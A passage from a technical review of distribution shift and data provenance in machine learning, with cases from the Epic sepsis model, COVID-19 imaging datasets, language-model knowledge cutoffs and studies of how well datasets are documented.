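An average loss of accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT, which first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than the user will tolerate. It tests separately for losses due to changed inputs and losses due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If it finds such a subgroup, it then tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the loss. SHIFT does not need a detailed causal graph.

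In one case, Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. For both kinds of shift, the tests pointed to the number of emergency department visits. They say that when a variable is linked to both kinds, its definition may have changed. They checked how the data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals counted these visits differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

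In another case, a model of public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUROC in Louisiana from 0.69 to 0.73. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables, raised it to 0.75, although the margins of error overlap. SHIFT can also miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each place, it detected a changed relation within a subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests.

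Other recent methods are simpler but can assign too much or too little to concept shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, tests for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining loss to concept shift. This corresponds to changing the mix first, so in the haze example it would attribute 0.060 to the relation, the highest of the four answers. That remaining loss would also include the effect of any unrecorded input.

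*WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors in parallel, one of which reacts only to changes in the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the method diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. If the other monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor does not, it diagnoses a concept shift. The method could therefore misdiagnose a concept shift as covariate shift if the inputs change at the same time.

### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal concept shift

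All the decompositions above need labels from deployment, because a classifier's accuracy can differ even when the images and its predictions are the same. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 images, 200 of which show timber plantations. The classifier labels all the plantations as forest and is right on 720 of the other 800 images. Its accuracy is 92% if the agency counts plantations as forest, but 72% if it counts them as cropland.

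The pixels, features, predictions and confidence scores are identical in both worlds. A program that uses only these must give the same estimate of accuracy in both, so its estimate is wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. A larger sample or a better detector would not help.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that even complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the deployment inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment. Determining it also requires assumptions that leave only one possible P(y|x) in deployment. Covariate shift is one such assumption if all the deployment inputs also occur in training, and label shift is another. No single method works for both, because the two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the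 same data, as in the wetland example.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that give a set of possible labels instead of one. Comparing explanations of a model's predictions doesn't solve the problem either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the relation changes but the comparison cannot detect it.

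Methods for estimating accuracy without labels can still be useful when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on labelled data from the training distribution, so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's known accuracy on that data. The share of deployment predictions above the same threshold is then the estimate of deployment accuracy. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. For the agency with the plantations, the method would give the same estimate in both scenarios.

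A few labels would distinguish the two worlds. If the agency's staff label ten plantation images, the classifier will be right on all ten in one world and on none in the other. The staff must use the agency's current definition, because copying labels from the old map would make the second world look like the first.

### How provenance narrows the candidates

The agency could also settle the plantation question by comparing the definition of forest in the dataset's documentation with the one in its own rules. If they differ, that establishes a concept shift without a statistical test. Labels are still useful for measuring how much the shift reduces accuracy.

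Dates can also rule out causes. Suppose a classifier's accuracy was steady until January 2022 and dropped in February. The records list new labelling rules in June 2021, processing baseline 04.00 in January 2022 and an extension to a new region in May 2022. The extension came too late to explain the drop, and the labelling rules would probably have had an effect sooner, so the new baseline is the most likely cause of the three.

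The agency can then test the suspected change directly by taking labelled images from before it, adding 1,000 to every stored value and running the classifier again. The ground, the weather and the labels are the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the offset. For a change in labelling rules, people can label the same few hundred images under both sets of rules and count the disagreements.

A detailed record can make the repair easier. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that correcting for different labelling policies may require people to relabel some of the data. But if the original labels distinguished plantations from natural forest, and the dataset's builders merged the two categories only later, a program can relabel the data under the new definition.

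Leest and colleagues show how much depends on identifying the right source. Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, while the users are as active as ever. The team compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels, one that assumes the users changed and one that assumes the recording changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1:

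| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right, but a wrong assumption makes the estimate worse than if the team had ignored the change.

Metadata can show which assumption applies. The software can record whether each match succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the program processed them. Leest and colleagues use these fields to reproduce the faults in older, labelled data, which they also reweight to resemble the current users. In tests on the subscriber data with missing values, this combination had an average error in F1 of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for the method that assumes the users changed. The team introduced the faults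 itself and assumed that the metadata identified them correctly, so results with real faults may be worse. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates improved as the metadata identified more of them.

A large change in the metadata is not necessarily harmful. In one week of a simulated deployment, matching failed for a substantial share of the users' profiles, but repairing it would have improved accuracy only a little. A change in how the software classified payments reduced accuracy more. The agency should therefore measure how each recorded change affects accuracy before deciding which to repair.

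### When several conditions change together

Records can mislead when two conditions change at the same time. Suppose that the agency's labelled images all come from two groups:

| Season | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% right, 800 images | No images |
| Rainy | No images | 60% right, 200 images |

The loss of 30 points could come from the offset, the rain or both. Statisticians call such conditions confounded. More images from the same two groups would not separate their effects, and the data would not support a formula that attributed 15 points to each.

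The agency needs images from one of the empty cells, and it can make them by subtracting 1,000 from the pixel values of the 200 rainy-season images. It then runs the classifier on them again. If accuracy rises to 85%, the offset caused 25 of the 30 points lost. The season, or something else that changed with it, caused the other 5. The agency can't convert a rainy-season image into a dry-season one this way, so isolating the effect of the season would require labelled images from an earlier rainy season.

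Hospitals often differ in several ways at once, and they can seldom undo one difference to test its effect. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that a model performed worse on data from two other sources than on data from Duke University, where it was developed. At Emory University, the patients were younger, a larger proportion were Black, and 26% of the cases were malignant, compared with 46% in Duke's test data. In the third dataset, from the company iCAD, the patients were older and nearly all the cases were malignant. The model's overall scores on the three datasets are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed to the worse performance. The effect of race cannot be checked in the iCAD data because that dataset does not report it.

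An experiment designed to isolate one cause of accuracy loss may still include others. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applied causal attribution to models that outline structures in scans. When the experiment changed who drew the reference outlines, the method attributed two to three times as much of the loss to the annotators as to image acquisition. But acquisition still contributed 1.6–5.8%, probably because different annotators had worked on different sets of cases or had changed their habits over time.

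The true cause may also be missing from the record. Suppose a new contractor started labelling the agency's images in the same week as the baseline changed, and nobody recorded it. The timing would suggest that the baseline caused the loss of accuracy, and every table that grouped errors by baseline would seem to confirm it. If subtracting 1,000 failed to restore the accuracy, the agency would know to look for other changes that week.

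## Cases from hospitals and language models

A person can see a cloud in a satellite image, but often can't detect a mismatch between training and deployment data by looking at a single hospital record or piece of text. The developer may also be a company that shares its provenance records only with customers or not at all.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection makes the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are easy to miss. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that warns staff of sepsis. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that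 triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic's information sheet reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

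In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to the labels. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US health authorities' and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's inputs included antibiotics.

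An invented example shows how much the timing of scores can matter when evaluating such a model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Suppose the evaluation uses scores from after the doctor ordered antibiotics for half of the patients with sepsis, and these patients outrank a patient without sepsis 95% of the time. The other half have only earlier scores and outrank a patient without sepsis 60% of the time. The AUROC is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775. If the evaluation uses only early scores, and the 60% rate holds for all patients with sepsis, the AUROC falls to 0.60. The extra 0.175 comes from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

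Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model would have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed, about 7% of the hospitalizations with sepsis. The objection about thresholds applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. This version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, so tuning could hardly have raised the AUROC either if it mainly meant choosing a threshold. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two sides defined sepsis differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other published AUROCs for the model range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

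Epic also said that its customers had "complete transparency". TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that hospital administrators could see the formula and the inputs, and that a customer website had accuracy figures and information on training. Outsiders had no such access. A customer who learned that the labels came from bills had good reason to be wary. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) notes that recorded sepsis diagnoses rose measurably because insurers paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. But a customer could find the figure of 0.63 only by testing the model on local patients, not from a description of the labels.

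### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The same model was running at Michigan when COVID-19 arrived, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, who include the chair of the committee that made the decision, say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain fever used to have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 patients with COVID-19 and the same fever arrive, and 4 of them have sepsis. Across both groups, the risk of sepsis drops from 20% to 24 in 200, or 12%. A model with no input for the virus still calculates 20%. This is concept shift for that model, although a model that received the result of a COVID-19 test might have handled both groups correctly.

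Other hospitals had a similar surge in alerts. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals* reports that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2). Some of these alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study counted alerts, not errors, so it can't show how much of the increase came from sicker patients and how much from the changed meaning of a fever.

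The model's release date alone showed that its training data contained no COVID-19 patients. But before 2020, nobody would have put the disease on a list of conditions to check. Once it had arrived, a reader could mark it as absent from the data but could not tell whether the model would raise too many alerts or too few. Nurses at Michigan noticed and reported the problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy and suggest running a model silently in a new setting before staff see its output.

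### The second version of the model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version replaced the billing labels with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

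Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, they set each threshold so that alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
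| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, so the new one is clearly better. This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. It's hard to say which change helped most, because Epic changed the labels, the model type and where the model was trained all at once.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model also did worse at the two sites that treat mainly complex cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for the original version, which performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.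 A record of the patient mix at the development sites would help a cancer hospital judge how well the model might work there.

Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if blood count results were not yet available. This left patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a usable score, so the team excluded them. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 omits many of the patients the model is supposed to find.

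Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the label by comparing one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The scores covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had used to retrain the model, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and 0.85 under one for public-health surveillance. Changing the definition can thus raise or lower the AUROC by several hundredths, even with the same patients and model.

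Timing had a larger effect in one of their checks. When they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. There was no similar drop when they cut off the scores at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. The definition and the timing could therefore both have contributed to the gap that the Michigan team found in 2021, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

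### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, researchers rushed to train models that recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, found 2,212 papers and examined in detail the 61 that were relevant and documented their methods adequately. They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use, although reported accuracies for X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%.

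Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a pneumonia dataset by Kermany and colleagues. Its patients were all between one and five years old, which the papers commonly failed to mention. Many researchers had evidently obtained a copy from the data-sharing site Kaggle, since they called it the "Mooney" dataset and not by its original name. In the extreme case, where all the COVID-19 patients are adults, the training data look like this:

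| | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Many images | No images |
| Children | No images | Many images |

Age and disease are confounded, like the season and the processing baseline in the agency's images. A network can classify every image correctly just by telling adults from children. A random test split also has no children with COVID-19 and no adults without it, so the network would get a perfect score there too. In a hospital for adults where 10% of pneumonia patients have COVID-19, the same network would diagnose COVID-19 in all of them and be right 10% of the time. Roberts and colleagues did not rerun the models, so nobody knows how close the real ones came to this.

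If each class in a dataset comes from a different source, a model can use traces of the source in place of signs of disease. An experiment by Maguolo and colleagues makes this danger plausible. With the lungs removed from the images, a network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and nearly 1. It could also identify COVID-19 cases with an AUROC of 0.68.

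Some datasets were also assembled from others and republished under a new name, and Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein" datasets. The compilers of one did not realise that one of its component datasets already contained another. In one of the 13 papers that reported a test on outside data, the test dataset included both of the datasets used for training, so a model could score well by memorising training images.

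To find these problems, which a high accuracy score did not reveal, a reader has to list the components of a dataset, trace each one to the people who collected the images, and compare the patients' ages and the image sources between the classes. The list also shows whether training and test data overlap. Hospitals usually store scans in DICOM format, which includes metadata such as the scanner's manufacturer, but contributors to public collections often lost this metadata when they converted the images to ordinary picture files. Of the 37 deep-learning papers in the review, 26 did not report the demographics of the patients in their training and test sets.

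Tracing an image to its source can't confirm the diagnosis if the source kept no evidence of it. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections without proof that the patient had COVID-19. Roberts and colleagues suggest also running the model on images from before the pandemic, because every positive result on those images is an error.

### Knowledge cutoffs of language models

Developers of language models often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their collection of training text ends. This very short provenance record lets users anticipate a shift over time. Some questions asked after that date concern events missing from the training data, and others have a new correct answer, which is concept shift. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a question about workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Meta's Llama 3.1 relied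 on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that the European Union had adopted this level as its limit in February 2024.

A single date may be misleading if the training text comes from many sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. They measured the match by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), with pᵢ for the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it,

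perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token gets a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. At 0.2 it is 5. The method has four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collect the version from each month between April 2016 and April 2023.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
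4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's developers removed Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still had an effective cutoff around January 2020 because other websites reproduce Wikipedia's text.

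To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of the pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was from before 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions still contain a lot of old text. Software that removes duplicates had also missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

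A comparison of two versions of the Pythia model supports this explanation. The Pile's compilers had deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. The cutoff evidently depends on the amount of text from each period as well as the latest date. The method works only with access to the model's probabilities, and a model that matches the 2019 text best may still know some facts from 2022.

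Pęzik and colleagues estimate a model's training cutoff using only its answers to questions. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about events that were hard to predict. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a program found the dates at which the average score dropped. The score for xAI's Grok-4 first dropped in November 2024, the cutoff xAI had stated. The score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI had stated July 2024. Asking the models for their cutoffs did not help, as Grok-4 gave a date a year too early and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

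Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops in performance on questions about events, a partial one for events from February 2023 and a steep one for events from December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial drop marks the end of an early phase of training. But models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot also had a drop for events from late February 2023, so a common cause seems more likely, such as harder questions after that date or less web text about the events.

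The measured cutoff date also depends on the kind of fact tested. Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of Llama 3.3 at October 2023, near the stated date of December 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on monthly economic figures and share prices. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing for data after mid-2021. A model can therefore answer correctly about a major news event from 2023 but fail to give the inflation rate from 2022.

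### A gap between benchmark and use

Qian and colleagues considered backtests, in which investors judge a forecasting model by its predictions for past dates. If the training text includes the outcomes, the model may reproduce them from memorized text, which it cannot do when it forecasts next month's inflation.

The team's benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. For most of them, the model chooses among four values. The main score excludes numerical facts that could be answered correctly by repeating last month's value, so guessing scores about 27%. In a separate question, the model picks a value and labels it as known or guessed.

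OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, got 76% of the scored facts right but labeled only 38% of all the facts as known. A backtest can be misleading even if an investor keeps only the facts that the model labels as unknown. On those facts, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time for dates within its measured period of knowledge and 33% of the time for later dates. A backtest on the earlier dates would overstate its accuracy in use by about 42 percentage points. The relevant difference between the two periods is whether the training text could have contained the outcome.

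Telling GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date cut the share of answers it labeled as known from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. The questions were multiple-choice and came without news reports, so a forecaster with current reports might do better than 33%. The gap would differ in size in a real trading test, but its cause would be the same.

OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-5, September 2024, was enough to make any backtest on earlier years suspect. An error in a stated cutoff can affect some users and not others. Llama 3.3's recall of figures such as interest rates ended well before its stated cutoff, so an investor who tests it only on months after that cutoff is safe. Someone who asks it for an interest rate from 2022 is likely to get a guess, though its responses often indicated that it had such figures for dates up to early 2023.

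### Which failures a record would have revealed

| Failure | When a record could reveal it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Children as the comparison group for COVID-19 | Before use | The original dataset covers only ages one to five |
| Backtests on years the model has read about | Before use | The developer published the cutoff |
| Sepsis labels taken from bills | After the failure | Customers had information on training, but a local test exposed the problem |
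| COVID-19 test data that included training data | After the failure | Nobody had compared the lists of components |
| Old Wikipedia text in RedPajama | After the failure | The data were public, but finding the old copies took a search of the text |
| Sepsis alerts in the pandemic | Not at all | The disease did not exist when Epic built the model |
| Unconfirmed COVID-19 diagnoses | Not at all | The public collections required no proof |
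| Llama 3.3's missing economic figures | Not at all | A cutoff describes the text collected, not what the model retained |

Some of these entries depend on the reader. An Epic customer who knew hospital billing well might have rejected the sepsis labels before using the model, while an outside researcher could not have read their description. The stated date of RedPajama's Wikipedia copy was correct, and a reader who trusted it would have been more confident than one who had no date.

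Better records would help most with the failures that people explained only afterwards. If each COVID-19 dataset had come with a machine-readable list of its components, a program could have found the overlap before anyone trained a model. A count of Wikipedia pages by year would have shown RedPajama's users that most of the text was old. Epic could have published its sepsis model's definition of sepsis next to the AUROC, so that hospitals with a different definition knew to test the model themselves before using it.

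## Whether records are written, complete and used

The agency in Assis can learn about a cloud limit from a datasheet only if the dataset's builders record the limit and somebody at the agency reads the datasheet. Researchers have studied both steps, but mostly with small groups of people and with a focus on ethics rather than dataset shift.

### What engineers notice with a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help by giving 23 machine-learning engineers an invented assignment. A chain of jewellery stores wanted software to detect faces in security footage and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs of faces and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 71% appeared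 to show men and 89% white people. A model trained on them would probably be less accurate for women and for people who are not white.

Boyd picked 11 of the engineers at random to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily consented. After the task, Boyd interviewed all 23, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal problems. The table shows when each engineer first raised an ethical problem:

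| First mention | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement. The one who didn't was the only one who never raised a problem. Seven engineers raised problems during the task, four of them while reading the datasheet.

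Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed problems earlier and more often. "Earlier" means before the interview. Boyd did not compare times in minutes because it was often unclear when an engineer had first recognised a problem. The numbers are also small. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up during the task anyway, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

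The experiment measured whether engineers noticed ethical problems, but the assignment also involved a dataset shift, from good photographs to security footage, and many of the engineers noticed it. One of them read in the datasheet that every photograph was centred on a face, and realised that a model for real security cameras would need extra steps. Boyd did not compare how often engineers with and without the datasheet noticed the shift, so the experiment can't show whether the datasheet helped. All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset altogether had a datasheet, which hints that it did.

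A direct test could give two groups the same land-cover model and the same assignments, some under clear skies and some under cloud, but give only one group the record of the training data. The researchers would count how often each group used the model where it was likely to fail, and how often it rejected the model where it would have worked. Without the second count, a record that led people to reject the model every time would look like a success. Some experiments come close. *You'd Better Stop!* and *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) are about how people work with a model when its inputs have shifted. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) varied a model's stated accuracy and its accuracy in practice, but not the description of its data.

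### How other users react

Many people who depend on a model are not engineers. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed descriptions of the training data behind four systems to 27 people, ranging from beginners to those with machine-learning experience. The systems recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applications and identified speakers. The descriptions for the bail and facial-expression systems contained warning signs, such as small samples and very uneven demographics.

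The median trust score was 26.5 for the systems with warning signs and 31 for the other two, on a scale from 6 to 42. Beginners and experts reacted similarly. But the same two systems always had the warning signs, so part of the difference may come from a general distrust of software that decides on bail.

One participant said that if only 1% of the people in the admissions data came from India, an applicant from India would have grounds to doubt the system's decision, which is almost exactly how the user of a cloud histogram would reason. In a less helpful reaction, a participant lost trust on learning that online workers had processed some of the data, having expected a clever algorithm to do it.

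The format of a description can matter as well as its contents. In a later experiment with 39 people, Anik and Bunt (*Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, 2024) described the training data of an automated hiring system either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate people's criticisms of the system were.

### What people write when asked

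Busy people often write much less in a datasheet than Boyd did in the one carefully prepared for the experiment. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people from four teams at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They also asked each person to answer the 51 questions from "Datasheets for Datasets" about a dataset they had recently worked with. Of the 11 completed datasheets the researchers analysed, only one had detailed answers throughout. Many answers in the others were a single line or just "yes".

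Participants gave some of their least detailed answers about facts that a user would need to anticipate a shift. Asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five participants said there were none, and others mentioned only restrictions from policies or regulations. Participants who worked with finished datasets often didn't know how the data had been collected, while those closer to the collection had trouble with questions about cleaning and labelling. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer.

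The same division of work could easily leave a cloud filter unrecorded, because the team that writes the record may not know what cloud limit the team that downloads the images used. It could also explain a double correction like the one suspected in TerraMesh, if each team assumed that the other had not changed the pixel values.

The company gave its staff little reason to keep better records. "My job is to ship stuff," one data scientist said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) also cites research that found a lack of organisational incentives. One of the four teams had begun to record provenance on its own, but only after useful data turned out to be unusable because nobody had documented them.

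Participants also said that colleagues tended to glance at the documentation and then ask for a meeting. Nearly everyone in Boyd's experiment read the datasheet, but those engineers had a researcher watching them and no colleague to ask. Engineers probably read documentation less often in ordinary work.

These findings come from one company, and Heger and colleagues don't regard their study as a fair test of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a 15-page document, although Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions to each dataset. Most participants also chose datasets that grow continuously, so questions such as when the data were collected had no fixed answer. A shorter list suited to the dataset might have produced better records.

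Several participants thought that the program that creates a dataset is a better record than any document. This is reasonable for an exclusion rule, because a download script with a cloud limit of 1% contains the exact threshold, which necessarily matches what the program did. But the script doesn't show why the builders chose that limit, and a search that somebody made by hand on a website leaves no script.

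### Four obstacles to adoption

Researchers have proposed many formats for documenting datasets, but few have become standard practice. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, looked for reasons in 59 publications, 51 of which proposed a tool or format. They identified four patterns that may hinder adoption:

- Designers disagree about how documentation helps. Some want dataset creators to reflect on their choices, some want users to be able to scrutinise the data, and some want to tidy up disorganised archives. The designers seldom provided evidence that their tools achieved these aims.
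- Most tools are general-purpose, and few designers consulted the people who would use them. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users or other affected groups, and only two built those people's suggestions into the tool.
- Filling in a record takes work that designers rarely discuss. For example, a question about how much the labellers earned assumes that the writer can see the company's payment records.
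- Designers tend to leave the task of fitting the tool into existing software and rules to somebody else, at some later date.

The review is based on what designers wrote about their tools, not on observations of people who declined to use them, so it can't establish that these patterns are the cause. The interviews by Heger and colleagues support at least two of them, since participants complained about the time documentation took and wanted it to be part of the software they already used. General-purpose design also helps explain why so few formats have a field for cloud cover, because someone designing one form for medical records, photographs and text has no particular reason to include one.

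Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that institutions take on more of the work instead of leaving it to individual engineers. A conference can refuse a dataset that has no metadata, as NeurIPS now does, and an employer can count documentation as part of the job. Even when documentation is required, people may give one-word answers if nobody checks what they write.

### How complete published records are

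Each dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, can have a card, which is a page of documentation with suggested sections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of the cards had all the suggested sections filled in, compared with only 7.9% among datasets that nobody had downloaded.

The gap may exist because well-documented datasets attract more users, because popular datasets come from organisations with more staff, or both. Whatever the reason, a famous dataset is likely to have a full card, but someone who needs images of an unusual region may have to use an obscure dataset with almost no documentation.

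A dataset card with every section filled in may still leave out what the user needs. In the cards of the most downloaded datasets, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70% of the text. Users need the structure to load the files, but they learn little from it about which images the builders discarded. A section on data collection can count as filled in even if it doesn't mention a limit on cloud cover.

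Model cards have similar gaps. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier audits in which cards covered training data and intended use better than limitations and evaluation. A user may therefore learn roughly what a model was trained on but not how much its accuracy drops on other data. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an ethics audit of 256 model cards, in which the most common themes were risky model behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

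For speech, the relevant conditions include who is speaking and in what setting. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of how people document voice datasets, describes an earlier proposal to record the speakers' demographics and the domain and context of the speech. It also cites interviews in which industry teams considered their datasets the most important place to improve fairness but had no process for making them representative.

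The audits differ in how much they can reveal about dataset shift:

| Audit | Sample | What the researchers checked | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* | 7,433 dataset cards | Filled-in sections and their length | Not checked |
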